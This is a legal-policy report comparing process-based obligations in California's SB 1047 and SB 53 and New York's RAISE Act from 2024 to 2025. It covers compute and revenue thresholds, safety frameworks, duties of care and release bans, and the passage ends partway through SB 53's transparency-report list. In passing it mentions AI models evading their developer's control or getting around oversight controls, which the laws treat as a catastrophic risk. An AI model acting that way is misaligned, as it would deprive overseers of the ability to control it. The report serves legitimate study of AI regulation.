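# Process-Based Obligations in California's and New York's Frontier AI Bills, 2024 to 2025

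## What do these bills cover, and what is a process-based obligation?

In 2024 and 2025, the legislatures of California and New York passed three bills addressing the risk that the most powerful artificial intelligence models contribute to a disaster. Lawmakers were concerned that a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, carry out a cyberattack without human supervision, or escape its developer's control. California's governor vetoed the first bill, SB 1047. SB 53 is now law in California, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws mainly require companies to write down how they handle catastrophic risk, publish and follow what they wrote, and report serious incidents. Neither law makes a model's release depend on its test scores.

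### The bills and their dates

- SB 1047 (California). State senator Scott Wiener introduced it on 7 February 2024, and the two houses amended it ten times, going by the versions in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. The Assembly passed it on 28 August by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate on 29 August by 30 to 9, according to the tracker of Tech Policy Press. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.
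- SB 53 (California). Wiener introduced this narrower successor on 7 January 2025, the date in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, an archive copy of the law. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after his veto, and it has been in force since January 2026.
- The RAISE Act (New York). Alex Bores introduced it in the Assembly on 5 March 2025 and Andrew Gounardes in the Senate on 27 March. Both houses passed it on 12 June, but it reached Governor Kathy Hochul only in December, as Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, recount. She signed it on 19 December 2025 and signed the agreed changes on 27 March 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). New York opened a registration portal for developers on 10 November 2026.

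The two New York signatures reflect a state practice called the chapter amendment, in which the governor signs a bill on the understanding that the legislature will soon pass agreed changes to it. In this case, the legislature repealed the whole article that Hochul had signed in December and replaced it with one whose definitions match SB 53's almost word for word. "The RAISE Act" can therefore mean either text, and comparisons from 2025 describe the repealed one.

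### Which models and which companies

Every version of the bills defines a *frontier model* (SB 1047 used the term "covered model") by the amount of computation used to train it. During training, a developer runs data through a model and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers, called weights. The threshold is 10^26 additions and multiplications over the course of training. The final text of SB 1047 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024) also regulated operators of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster at that minimum would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations at its theoretical capacity, and longer in practice because real clusters fall short of that capacity.

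A count of operations does not measure danger, but a company can estimate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and consider how early developers can tell that the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify it. The department can only recommend a new threshold to the legislature, whereas SB 1047 would have had a state agency reset the threshold by regulation each year. In SB 53's findings, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

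The bills differ more in their monetary thresholds. Under SB 1047, a training run had to meet the operation count and also cost over $100 million at average cloud prices, as the developer reasonably assessed them. A lower threshold applied to *fine-tuning*, or training an existing model further on additional data. The RAISE Act as passed kept the $100 million threshold and added one for *distillation*, or using a large model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities. SB 53 has no training-cost threshold. It adds up the computation for the original run and all later modifications, and it reserves its heavier duties for a *large frontier developer*, one whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York has since adopted the same rule.

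| | SB 1047 (final text, 2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act as passed (2025) | RAISE Act as amended (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Over 10^26 operations, or fine-tuning of a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 | Over 10^26, later modifications included | Over 10^26, or distillation from such a model | Same as SB 53 |
| Training cost | Over $100 million (fine-tuning: over $10 million) | None | Over $100 million (distillation: over $5 million); developer's total over $100 million | None |
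| Revenue | None | Over $500 million a year for the heavier duties | None | Same as SB 53 |
| Harm in view | "Critical harm": mass casualties or, except for weapons, at least $500 million in damage | "Catastrophic risk": more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | "Critical harm": at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage | Same as SB 53 |

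The change from a cost threshold to a revenue threshold reduces some companies' obligations and keeps others covered. SB 1047 and the RAISE Act as passed would have fully bound a hypothetical start-up that had raised billions of dollars and spent $300 million on a training run above 10^26 operations but had almost no sales. Under the enacted laws, that start-up still has to report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts about its model, but it need not publish a safety framework until its revenue passes the threshold. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* accordingly describes the amendment as a narrowing. However, computing tends to get cheaper, and once 10^26 operations cost less than $100 million, a rich company could have trained a new model without being covered by SB 1047 or the original RAISE Act. The enacted laws avoid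 this problem because they do not depend on training cost.

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act cover only *foundation models*, which are trained on broad data for general use, so a very large model that only forecasts the weather would fall outside them. New York's law also applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at accredited colleges in the state. Morrison Foerster finds no express territorial limit in SB 53.

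### Which harms

SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act use the term *critical harm*, which refers to the deaths or damage themselves. The enacted laws use *catastrophic risk*, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to such harm. Both definitions require the harm to be of a certain size and to come about in one of a few listed ways.

SB 53 lists three kinds of model behavior that can create a catastrophic risk. The model can give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It can, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it can evade the control of its developer or user. Each of these poses a catastrophic risk only if more than 50 casualties or over $1 billion in damage could follow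 from a single incident. The summary in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* presents the size of the harm and the three behaviors as if any one of them were enough.

SB 53 covers a narrower set of harms than SB 1047 in some respects but not in others. It doubled the damage threshold and lacks SB 1047's catch-all for other grave harms of comparable severity. SB 1047 gave no number for "mass casualties", while SB 53 sets a casualty threshold at half that of the first RAISE Act. SB 53 also lists loss of control as a separate route to the harms it covers.

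The rules on causation loosened as well. Most harms from an AI model would involve a person choosing to misuse it, and New York's drafters changed the test for attributing such harms to the developer. The version of 3 June 2025 attributed the harm to the developer if its activities had made the harm substantially easier or more likely. The houses passed the 9 June version, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), three days later. It required that the developer's activities be a substantial factor, that the misuse be a foreseeable and probable consequence of them, and that other designs or safeguards could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it. SB 53 has none of these qualifiers, and New York's act has had none since it was later amended.

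The enacted laws exclude information that anyone could find in much the same form without a foundation model, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Neither state counts a fall in share value as property damage, so a stock market panic after an incident could not by itself reach the billion-dollar threshold.

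### Tests and frameworks

A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model can do something that would enable mass harm. Testers might give the model laboratory problems that would stop an untrained weapon-maker and compare its answers with those of working biologists, or put it in a mock computer network and count how many steps of a break-in it completes. The result is evidence of what the model can do under test conditions. Whether that ability amounts to a risk also depends on safeguards against malicious users, such as filters that block certain requests, and on what other people could do to the model afterwards. SB 1047 required the developer's testing procedure to take safeguards into account "as appropriate" and to cover later changes such as fine-tuning, access to new tools or the removal of safeguards.

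A *safety framework* is a developer's own written rules for running such tests and acting on the results. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act call it a "safety and security protocol" and the enacted laws call it a "frontier AI framework", but all the definitions center on "documented technical and organizational protocols" for dealing with the gravest risks. The idea came from the industry. California's legislature found that the major developers had already voluntarily made such frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all developers were reporting consistently or fully enough. SB 53 makes the practice compulsory for large developers.

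### Three kinds of rule

Suppose that a state worries about models that could help make biological weapons. It could write any of these rules, all of them invented:

- A process-based obligation: "Before releasing a frontier model, a developer must publish its procedure for testing the model's knowledge of biological weapons, follow that procedure, and publish a summary of the results."
- A duty of reasonable care: "A developer must take reasonable care to prevent its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon."
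- An evaluation gate: "No developer may release a frontier model that answers more than 20 per cent of the questions on the state's biological weapons test correctly."

If a company's new model answers 35 per cent of the test questions, the process-based obligation requires the company to publish that figure and lets it release the model unless its own procedure forbids it. Under the duty of reasonable care, the figure becomes evidence. A court may later find that the company acted as a careful developer would have if it released the model behind strong filters, but probably not if it released the model with no protection. Under the evaluation gate, the release is illegal however good the filters are.

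The three rules can also give different results when a model scores low. Suppose the model scores only 5 per cent, the company releases it, and someone uses it to make a weapon anyway, because the test was a poor one. The company has satisfied the gate and the process-based obligation, but it may still have broken the duty of reasonable care if a careful developer would have noticed that the test was poor. The duty of care is therefore sometimes the most demanding of the three.

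A provision can be classified by who sets the pass mark, who judges the result, and what follows from a bad one. Under an evaluation gate, the state or a body it trusts sets the mark in advance, the result is judged by comparing two numbers, and a bad result stops the release. Under a duty of reasonable care, nobody sets a mark in advance. The developer judges first and a court may judge last, often after the harm has occurred, and a bad result obliges the developer to respond as a careful developer would. Under a process-based obligation, the developer sets any pass mark and judges its own model against it. After a bad result, the law requires only the steps in the procedure, which usually include disclosure.

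None of the final texts contains an evaluation gate. SB 1047 as the legislature passed it combined process-based obligations with a duty of reasonable care. Courts were to assess reasonable care using four considerations, "relevant but not conclusive": the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. The bill also forbade the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and the RAISE Act as passed had a similar ban. The Future of Privacy Forum classifies New York's ban as strict liability, meaning liability without regard to fault. That is partly right, because the ban depends on how risky the model is, not on how hard the developer tried. But the ban specifies no test or score, and the developer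 would have been the first to judge what counted as unreasonable, so for practical purposes it belongs with the duty of care.

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act contain neither the ban nor the duty of care. They mention care only in their opening findings, where both legislatures observe that collective safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care". The remaining obligations concern process, but a large developer must comply with its own framework as well as publish it, and New York's attorney general can seek a penalty from one that does not. If a company promises in its framework to hold back any model that crosses a certain threshold, releasing such a model breaks the law. However, the company sets that threshold itself and may change it if it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

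## How did SB 1047's condition for releasing a model change during 2024?

Unlike the two enacted laws, every version of SB 1047 directly limited the release of dangerous models. In February 2024, the bill required a developer to withhold a model if an unreasonable risk of disaster remained, but it exempted any developer that could certify its model had no dangerous abilities. By August, the exemption was gone, and the bill banned the release of any covered model that posed an unreasonable risk. No version required a state official to approve a model before release.

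SB 1047's condition for releasing a model changed most in the versions printed on 16 April, 20 June and 19 August 2024. The legislature printed twelve versions in all, ending with the *enrolled bill*, the text that both houses passed and sent to the governor. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) reproduces the official summary from each version, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) gives the dates of the last six.

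### The finding that spared a developer most of the bill

Until late June, the bill was based on the concept of a *hazardous capability*, meaning that a covered model could be used to enable one of four harms: mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; the same amount of damage from a model acting on its own in a way that would be a crime if a human did it; or a comparably severe threat to public safety. The harm also had to be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model".

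The bill's author and sponsors meant that last condition to exclude information that anyone could find online, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June. The committee thought the wording was too broad. If a robot stabbed many people, its maker might not be covered by the bill because a person could just as easily have done the same with a knife.

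The 7 February version of SB 1047 required a developer to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination", a finding that ruled out a hazardous capability in the planned model. The 16 April version renamed this finding a "limited duty exemption" and changed "shall determine" to "may determine", so a developer could skip the question and accept the full set of duties. In both versions the finding was a *capability determination*, which the developer made and certified about its own model. The new name was more accurate because the finding freed the developer from duties but did not guarantee that the model was safe.

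Suppose the April text had become law and an invented company, Larkspur, wanted to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. To claim the exemption in advance, Larkspur would have had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability. It would also have had to exclude the possibility that the model would come close to one, allowing for "a reasonable margin for safety", which the bill did not quantify. If a model that could guide a novice through every stage of making a weapon was hazardous, then one that could do so for most of the stages probably came close.

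Larkspur also had to account for what people might do to the model after training, such as removing its safeguards. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had modified the model to demonstrate it. A model that refused every question about nerve agents could still have a hazardous capability if an expert could remove the refusals and get useful answers.

Before training, there was no model to test, so the bill relied on comparison with a reference model. A developer could claim the exemption if its model would score lower than the reference on all the relevant benchmarks (standard tests of general performance) and would have no greater general capability. The reference had to be either a model outside the bill that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities" or another model that already had the exemption. The February version had required only the lower scores.

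This comparison would probably have helped few companies at the frontier. The April definition covered any model that a developer could expect to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Models outside the bill were therefore fairly weak, and a company spending heavily on a new model would not expect it to score below them. The company could instead compare its model with an exempt one, but that model must already have earned its exemption, most likely through tests after training. Each new model also had to score lower than the exempt model it relied on, so this route could not exempt successively higher-scoring models.

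If Larkspur decided that its model qualified, it had to send a certificate stating the basis for that decision to the Frontier Model Division, an office the bill would have created in the state's Department of Technology. The company would have signed under penalty of perjury, so a knowingly false certificate could have been a crime.

If Larkspur discovered that it had made an honest mistake, it still counted as compliant provided that it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the full set of duties. This rule was not in the February version of the bill, but it was in the 20 March version, which the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) analyzed. Because the 30 days ran from the end of training, the rule did not cover an error discovered in the third month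 after training.

A developer also could not rely on an unreasonable finding, meaning one that was wrong because the developer had overlooked a foreseeable risk or a foreseeable weakness in its tests. The bill treated a risk or weakness as foreseeable if, by the time of release, it was already known to another developer of a comparable model, a federal or state body named in the bill, or a testing organization that one of those bodies had cited. The text did not require anyone to have published the discovery, so on a literal reading a developer could have lost its exemption over a flaw that only a competitor knew about.

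### Training without the exemption

The early bill restricted training as well as release. A developer that could not make the finding, or chose not to, could still train its model, but it first had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build a way to shut down every copy in its control, and write its safety and security protocol. It also could not begin training if an unreasonable risk remained that someone, or the model itself, could use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm.

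The protocol had to identify "specific tests and test results" sufficient to rule out a hazardous capability, allowing for a safety margin and later modification of the model. It had to explain how the testing procedure accounted for fine-tuning by outside experts trying to bring out dangerous abilities, and for the possibility that the model could help build another dangerous model. Third parties had to be able to repeat the tests from the description.

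This provision required the developer to set a pass mark in advance. Larkspur, for example, might have written that it would consider biological weapons capability ruled out if its model answered fewer than 10 per cent of a set of laboratory questions correctly after specialists had fine-tuned it for a month. The company would have chosen the questions, the length of the fine-tuning and the threshold.

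After training, Larkspur had to test the model thoroughly enough to decide whether it now qualified for the exemption. If it did, the company had to send the Division another certificate under penalty of perjury, this time with the test methods and results. The certificate was due no later than 30 days after the model went into commercial, public or widespread use, so the state could have received the results after the model's release.

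If the model did not qualify, Larkspur could still release it, on several conditions:

- It had to put reasonable safeguards in place to prevent people from using the model's hazardous capabilities, or building another model with them, to cause a critical harm.
- It had to make sure, as far as reasonably possible, that investigators could trace the model's actions and any resulting harm back to the model and the responsible user.
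- It had to set reasonable requirements for other developers who built on the model.
- It had to refrain from release if an unreasonable risk remained that someone could use the hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm.

If a model had missed the pass mark by scoring 40 per cent on Larkspur's laboratory questions, the company would have remained under the full set of duties, but it could still have legally released the model if it reasonably judged that its safeguards had reduced the remaining risk enough.

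### Why the exemption was not a license

The April text did not create a license, because it gave the Frontier Model Division no power to refuse permission. A developer that determined that its own model met the condition submitted a certificate and could proceed. The Division's main tasks were to review annual certifications, publish summaries of them, advise the attorney general on possible violations and issue guidance. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that its June version of the bill "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime", and this description also fits the earlier versions.

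The exemption removed the protocol, the safeguards before release, the annual certification and the duty to refrain. Developers still had to publish their prices for commercial access and report safety incidents for exempt models, although the definition of an incident left out theft of an exempt model's weights and failures of the controls around it. The committee was therefore less exact when it described an exempt model as free from all of the bill's later requirements.

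Of all the provisions in these texts, the rules on guidance came closest to a pass mark set by the state. A developer without the exemption had to "implement all covered guidance", and a developer that claimed the exemption had to incorporate that guidance in its reasoning. In the April print, covered guidance meant relevant guidance from the Division and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, as well as industry best practices, including the testing procedures of comparable developers. Protocols also had to meet any other criteria that the Division stated in guidance for keeping a hazardous model safe. The Division could perhaps have used this power to specify which tests a protocol must contain and which results would count as passing, but the bill did not require it to do so or say how far such guidance could go.

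### How the exemption disappeared

The Senate passed the bill on 21 May (FastDemocracy, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024) by 32 votes to 1, with the exemption still in the text. The 5 June print no longer required the developer to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, only to "provide reasonable assurance" that the model had none and would not come close to having one. It added that reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty. A developer whose tests had found nothing alarming could meet this standard more easily.

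The Assembly committee proposed removing the exemption at its hearing on 18 June, and the 20 June version of the bill deleted it. The committee's main objection was that developers had to assess a model before it existed. It cited the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill and argued that a developer could not judge a model without training it, or train it without judging it first, so the bill prevented any training of frontier models.

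The Chamber's conclusion does not follow from the text. The finding had been optional since April, and a developer without it could start training once it had a protocol and the other protections in place, unless an unreasonable risk remained. But the Chamber was right that a company seeking an exemption before training had to predict the scores of a model it had not built.

The committee also argued that it made little sense to exempt some models from a bill whose premise was that models above a certain size are inherently risky. This argument is weaker, because the same analysis acknowledged that models trained with 10^26 operations "may end up being completely harmless". The committee addressed that possibility by letting the Frontier Model Division adjust the compute thresholds by regulation from 2027. Developers had decided whether each of their models qualified as harmless under the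 exemption, whereas the new version relied on a size threshold set by a state agency.

Removing the exemption gave every developer of a covered model the same duties. Before training, developers needed the protocol, the security measures and the ability to shut the model down. Before release, they had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing a critical harm and put reasonable safeguards in place.

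The committee also rewrote the restriction on release. It pointed out that "refrain" can mean merely to resist an impulse, so the old wording arguably required a developer only to try not to release a dangerous model. Under the new wording, a developer "shall not" release a covered model, or use it commercially or publicly, if there was an unreasonable risk that it could cause or enable a critical harm. The ban also covered derivatives, mainly copies and lightly modified versions of the model. The committee noted that under the old text, a developer could have copied its own model onto different hardware and claimed that the copy was exempt.

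The June changes also loosened other parts of the bill. They replaced the duty to refrain from training at unreasonable risk with a duty to take "other reasonable measures" against such risks. They removed the margin for safety and the requirement that testing include fine-tuning by outside experts who were trying to bring out dangerous abilities. Developers still had to consider applicable guidance from the Division and other bodies but no longer had to implement it, which removed the most plausible way for the state to set a standard that models had to pass.

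The protocol still had to name "specific tests and test results", which now had to be sufficient to give reasonable assurance that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk. The committee also proposed that, from 2028, developers would need a certificate of compliance from an accredited outside auditor before releasing a model. This was the only time in 2024 that any of these texts made release depend on another party's approval. The auditor would have certified that the developer had met its duties, not that the model had passed a test. The 3 July version replaced the certificate with a yearly audit.

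### What changed in August

The bill cleared the Assembly Appropriations Committee in mid-August with what Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) called "significant amendments". Some of these, which appeared in the print of 19 August, narrowed the ban on release. The June version banned releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it "can cause or enable" a critical harm. The August version changed this wording to "will cause or materially enable".

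The change from "can" to "will" could have affected the outcome of some cases. Suppose Larkspur's model could help someone make a pathogen, but the company offers it only through its own servers, with filters that block nearly all such requests. Under the June wording, a court might have found it enough that the model can enable the harm. Under the August wording, the court would have had to consider how likely the harm was, and the filters would have strongly supported the company's case.

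The August print also widened the ban, which in June had covered release and commercial or public use. It now covered any use of the model other than training it, reasonably evaluating it or complying with the law. A company that used a dangerous model only internally, for example to write its own software, would have come under the August ban. Under the June version, it could have argued that this use was neither commercial nor public.

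The certificate under penalty of perjury became a "statement of compliance" that the developer would send to the attorney general. The Frontier Model Division was removed from the bill, and the larger Government Operations Agency took over the yearly updating of the thresholds. By the time the houses voted on the enrolled bill at the end of August, "reasonable care" had also replaced "reasonable assurance" in the section on developers' duties. Developers therefore no longer had to vouch for a result, and could meet their duty even if the result turned out badly.

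### The final text, before and after training

Section 22603 of the enrolled bill, the version the California Legislature passed, follows the order in which a company builds a model. Before training, the developer had to have security measures against theft and unsafe modification, including by sophisticated attackers. It also had to be able to promptly carry out a *full shutdown* of the training run and of every copy and derivative it controlled. In planning a shutdown, it had to consider that switching off a model could disrupt critical infrastructure.

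The developer also needed the protocol before training began. The protocol had to set out protections that, if they worked, would satisfy the duty to take reasonable care not to produce a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Its requirements had to be objective and detailed enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed them. It had to identify a testing procedure, describe how the tests dealt with later modifications, and state when the developer would shut the model down. The developer then had to put senior staff in charge of carrying out the protocol as written and publish a copy, redacted only to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information.

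Before releasing a model, or using it in any other way the ban covered, the developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and record the tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure. It also had to take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards and to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that others could reliably attribute the model's actions to that model.

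The enrolled bill kept the phrase "specific tests and test results" but used it differently. From February to June, the phrase described the results that the protocol had to name in advance as good enough. In the enrolled bill, it described the record a developer had to keep of the tests it had actually used. The protocol now only had to identify a procedure that took reasonable care to evaluate whether the model posed an unreasonable risk, so a developer could wait until it had seen the test scores to argue about whether the risk was reasonable.

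Subdivision (c) of the enrolled bill banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill defined fifteen terms but not "unreasonable risk". If the assessment before release found that the model could enable a critical harm, release was not automatically illegal. The developer had to decide whether the risk was unreasonable with safeguards in place. Within 30 days after the first release or other covered use, the developer had to send the attorney general a statement, signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior, that included the outcome of the assessment. It also had to assess the risk that following its safety and security protocol might not be enough to prevent critical harms.

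A change to the definition of a derivative could have weakened the ban for models whose weights anyone can download. The June text counted any copy fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations as a derivative, but the enrolled bill counted such a copy only if the fine-tuning also cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this left out cheap fine-tuning, the most obvious way for a malicious user to remove a model's safeguards. The omission may have been a drafting slip. The protocol still had to address later modifications of every kind, and a court could have held that the original model had "materially enabled" the harm. Even so, a developer could have argued that the ban did not cover cheaply altered copies.

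### How a court would have weighed the protocol

Section 22606 gave the attorney general the power to sue and listed four factors for judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care. The factors were less binding in earlier versions of the bill. The February version required the Frontier Model Division to consider five factors when drafting model jury instructions for lawsuits by people injured by a model's hazardous capability. In April, the instructions were changed to cover lawsuits over violations of the developers' duties, and the state's Judicial Council, which makes rules for the courts, was free to ignore them. The enrolled bill put a shorter list in the statute itself, so any court deciding such a case would have had to treat the factors as relevant.

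Two invented companies show how the four factors might have worked. Larkspur writes a thin protocol with a few easy tests and follows it exactly. Marlow writes a more thorough protocol than any competitor's, then skips two of its tests to meet a launch date. Larkspur does well on faithful implementation but badly on the quality of its protocol and on the comparison with other developers of similarly powerful models. Marlow does well on quality and comparison but badly on implementation. The fourth factor, how rigorously each company investigated and managed the risks, probably counts against both. Because no factor was conclusive, Larkspur could not have defended itself simply by proving that it had followed its protocol, and Marlow's breach of its own protocol would not automatically have meant that it had been careless.

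Because the standard included a comparison with other developers, it would have changed over time. If competitors had improved their protocols, Larkspur's unchanged protocol would have become inferior. If most protocols in the industry had been poor, another poor one would have looked adequate by comparison, although a court could still have found it poor under the first factor. Publication would have made the comparison practical, because the attorney general and rival companies could have read each developer's protocol, at least in redacted form. SB 53 kept the publication requirement but not the duty of care, under which the published documents would have been evidence.

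The final list left out one question from the April list, whether following the protocol might plausibly have prevented the particular harm. A court could probably have reached that question under the ordinary rules on causation. The factors applied when a court decided whether a developer had exercised reasonable care, but the ban in subdivision (c) did not mention care. A careful company would therefore have broken the ban if its model still posed an unreasonable risk, and the bill did not list factors for deciding when a risk was unreasonable.

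### Which kind of rule each version contained

| | February to early June | Committee text, 18 June | Enrolled bill, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers under the full duties | Those without a capability determination | All developers of covered models | All developers of covered models |
| Role of test results | Protocol names in advance the results that would rule out a hazardous capability | Protocol names in advance the results that would give reasonable assurance | Developer records the tests and results that it used |
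| Guidance from the state | Developer must implement it | Developer must consider it | Developer must consider it |
| Limit on training | Refrain if an unreasonable risk remains | Take reasonable measures against such risks | Take reasonable care against such risks |
| Limit on release | Refrain if an unreasonable risk remains | Ban if there is an unreasonable risk that the model "can" enable critical harm | Ban if there is an unreasonable risk that the model "will" materially enable critical harm |
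| Developer's declaration to the state | Under penalty of perjury | Under penalty of perjury | Signed statement |

The early versions of SB 1047 contained process-based obligations, a duty to refrain from release based on a judgment about risk, and a capability determination. They had no evaluation gate, which would have required a good result before release. A good result on the capability determination instead relieved the developer of regulation, and a developer with a bad result could still release the model while meeting the duties that applied.

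The June text came closest to making release depend on test results. A protocol had to name the results that would give reasonable assurance, and the bill's definition of a protocol also required it to make compliance a condition of giving outsiders access to the model. A developer whose model missed the named results would have had trouble justifying its release, though it could still have pointed to safeguards or other evidence. The developer also chose those results itself. The June text included process-based obligations and the ban as well.

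During 2024 the legislature dropped from SB 1047 the developer's advance commitment to what results would count as passing, the state's binding guidance, the margin for safety and the duty to refrain from risky training. No version of the bill included a pass mark set by the state. The enrolled bill combined process-based obligations with an explicit duty of reasonable care and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. When Newsom vetoed the bill in September, that ban was the remaining limit on release. The developer would have applied it to its own model first, and a court might have reviewed that decision later if the attorney general had sued.

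## What does SB 53 require?

Most of SB 53's requirements for developers are in section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code, which Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* reproduces in full. These requirements take the place of the limits on release that SB 1047 would have imposed. Only large frontier developers must meet the heaviest requirement, which is to write and follow a safety framework. Smaller frontier developers must publish a short report with each new model and must not make false statements about catastrophic risk.

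### The duty to write and follow a framework

Under subdivision (a), a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework on its website. The statute does not define "implement" or "comply with", but they probably cover different failures. Suppose Larkspur, the invented company from the SB 1047 examples, promises in its framework that outside biologists will test every new model. It implements the promise by hiring biologists and arranging their access. If it later releases one model without their tests, it has implemented its framework but not complied with it, and the attorney general can seek a civil penalty.

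The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects. The first is how it incorporates national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. SB 53 names no standard and does not require developers to adopt any. A developer could apparently comply by explaining that it considered a standard and used only part of it. Early versions of SB 1047, by contrast, would have required developers to implement the guidance the bill covered.

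### Thresholds, mitigations and review before deployment

The next three subjects come closest to governing the release of a model.

A developer must describe how it approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. A threshold is a level of ability at which the developer starts to treat a model as more dangerous. Companies were already using such thresholds before the law. *CalCompute* (2025), a July analysis of SB 53 by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, cites two examples. Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an early-warning mark for a level at which a model could cut the cost of a serious cyberattack by a factor of ten or more. OpenAI had reported that its models were close to being able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, which would put them over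 its "high" risk threshold. SB 53 allows a developer to set several tiers of thresholds but does not require more than one.

The developer must then describe how it applies mitigations based on the results of those assessments. Mitigations could include filtering a model's answers, restricting who may use it, or withholding it. The statute lists none of these and does not tie mitigations to levels of capability.

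Finally, the developer must describe how it reviews its assessments, and the adequacy of its mitigations, as part of deciding whether to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". The last phrase matters because a company may use a model for its own research months before releasing it to customers. SB 53 does not define "extensively" or specify who must carry out the review. It also leaves any ban on going ahead after an unfavorable review to the company's own framework.

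Two invented frameworks show how much this leaves to the developer:

- Marlow writes that if a model can guide a biology graduate through most stages of making a known pathogen, it will release the model only after two outside teams have each spent four weeks trying to get past its filters and failed.
- Larkspur writes that it treats a model as high-risk if its leadership concludes, from a range of evidence, that the model could materially help someone make a biological weapon, and that it then applies proportionate safeguards.

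Both companies have described how they approach thresholds, mitigations and review. An investigator could establish fairly easily whether Marlow had kept its promise. Larkspur would be in breach only if its leadership had reached no conclusion, or had reached one and ignored it. The duty to comply is therefore stricter for the company that promised more, which gives a cautious legal department a reason to prefer Larkspur's wording. Publication creates an opposing incentive, because customers, journalists and legislators can compare the two documents.

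*Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis of the near-final text, explained that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and that developers need only explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. It seems that a company could not comply by stating that it does none of these things, although "whether", read literally, would allow that, because the statute defines a framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The attorney general could also object to a framework without any thresholds, because the second subject assumes that the developer uses some. Beyond that, SB 53 sets no minimum level of detail, so a framework need not match Marlow's detailed promise.

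### The other six subjects

The framework must also describe how the developer approaches:

- using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and test whether its mitigations work;
- revising the framework, including what triggers a revision and how the developer decides that a modified model needs a new transparency report;
- securing the weights of unreleased models against theft or tampering by insiders or outsiders;
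- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
- governing itself internally so that its staff carry out all of these processes;
- assessing and managing catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the controls meant to oversee it.

SB 53 requires a developer's framework to address the use of third parties, but it does not require the developer to hire them. A developer could presumably write that it consults outside assessors only for certain risks, or only when its own staff lack the expertise. The framework must also describe the developer's security practices, but SB 53 does not specify what kind of attacker they must withstand. SB 1047 would have required protections against sophisticated attackers.

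### Changing the framework

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". The developer may conclude that nothing needs to change, and it does not have to publish the review.

A large frontier developer that makes a material modification to its frontier AI framework must publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 does not define "material" or set a standard for the justification. A developer could probably meet the requirement by writing that a competitor had released a similar model with weaker safeguards.

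The 30 days also allow the change to take effect before the public learns of it. Larkspur could loosen its framework on 1 March, release a model under the new rules on 2 March, and publish the change on 31 March. The report it must publish with the model might reveal something, because it must summarize the steps taken under the framework. But the explanation for the change could come four weeks after the release. The section also leaves unclear whether the old framework, still on Larkspur's website, binds the company in the meantime.

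### The transparency report

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a *transparency report* before or at the moment it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report must give:

- the developer's website and a way for a person to contact the developer;
- the model's release date;
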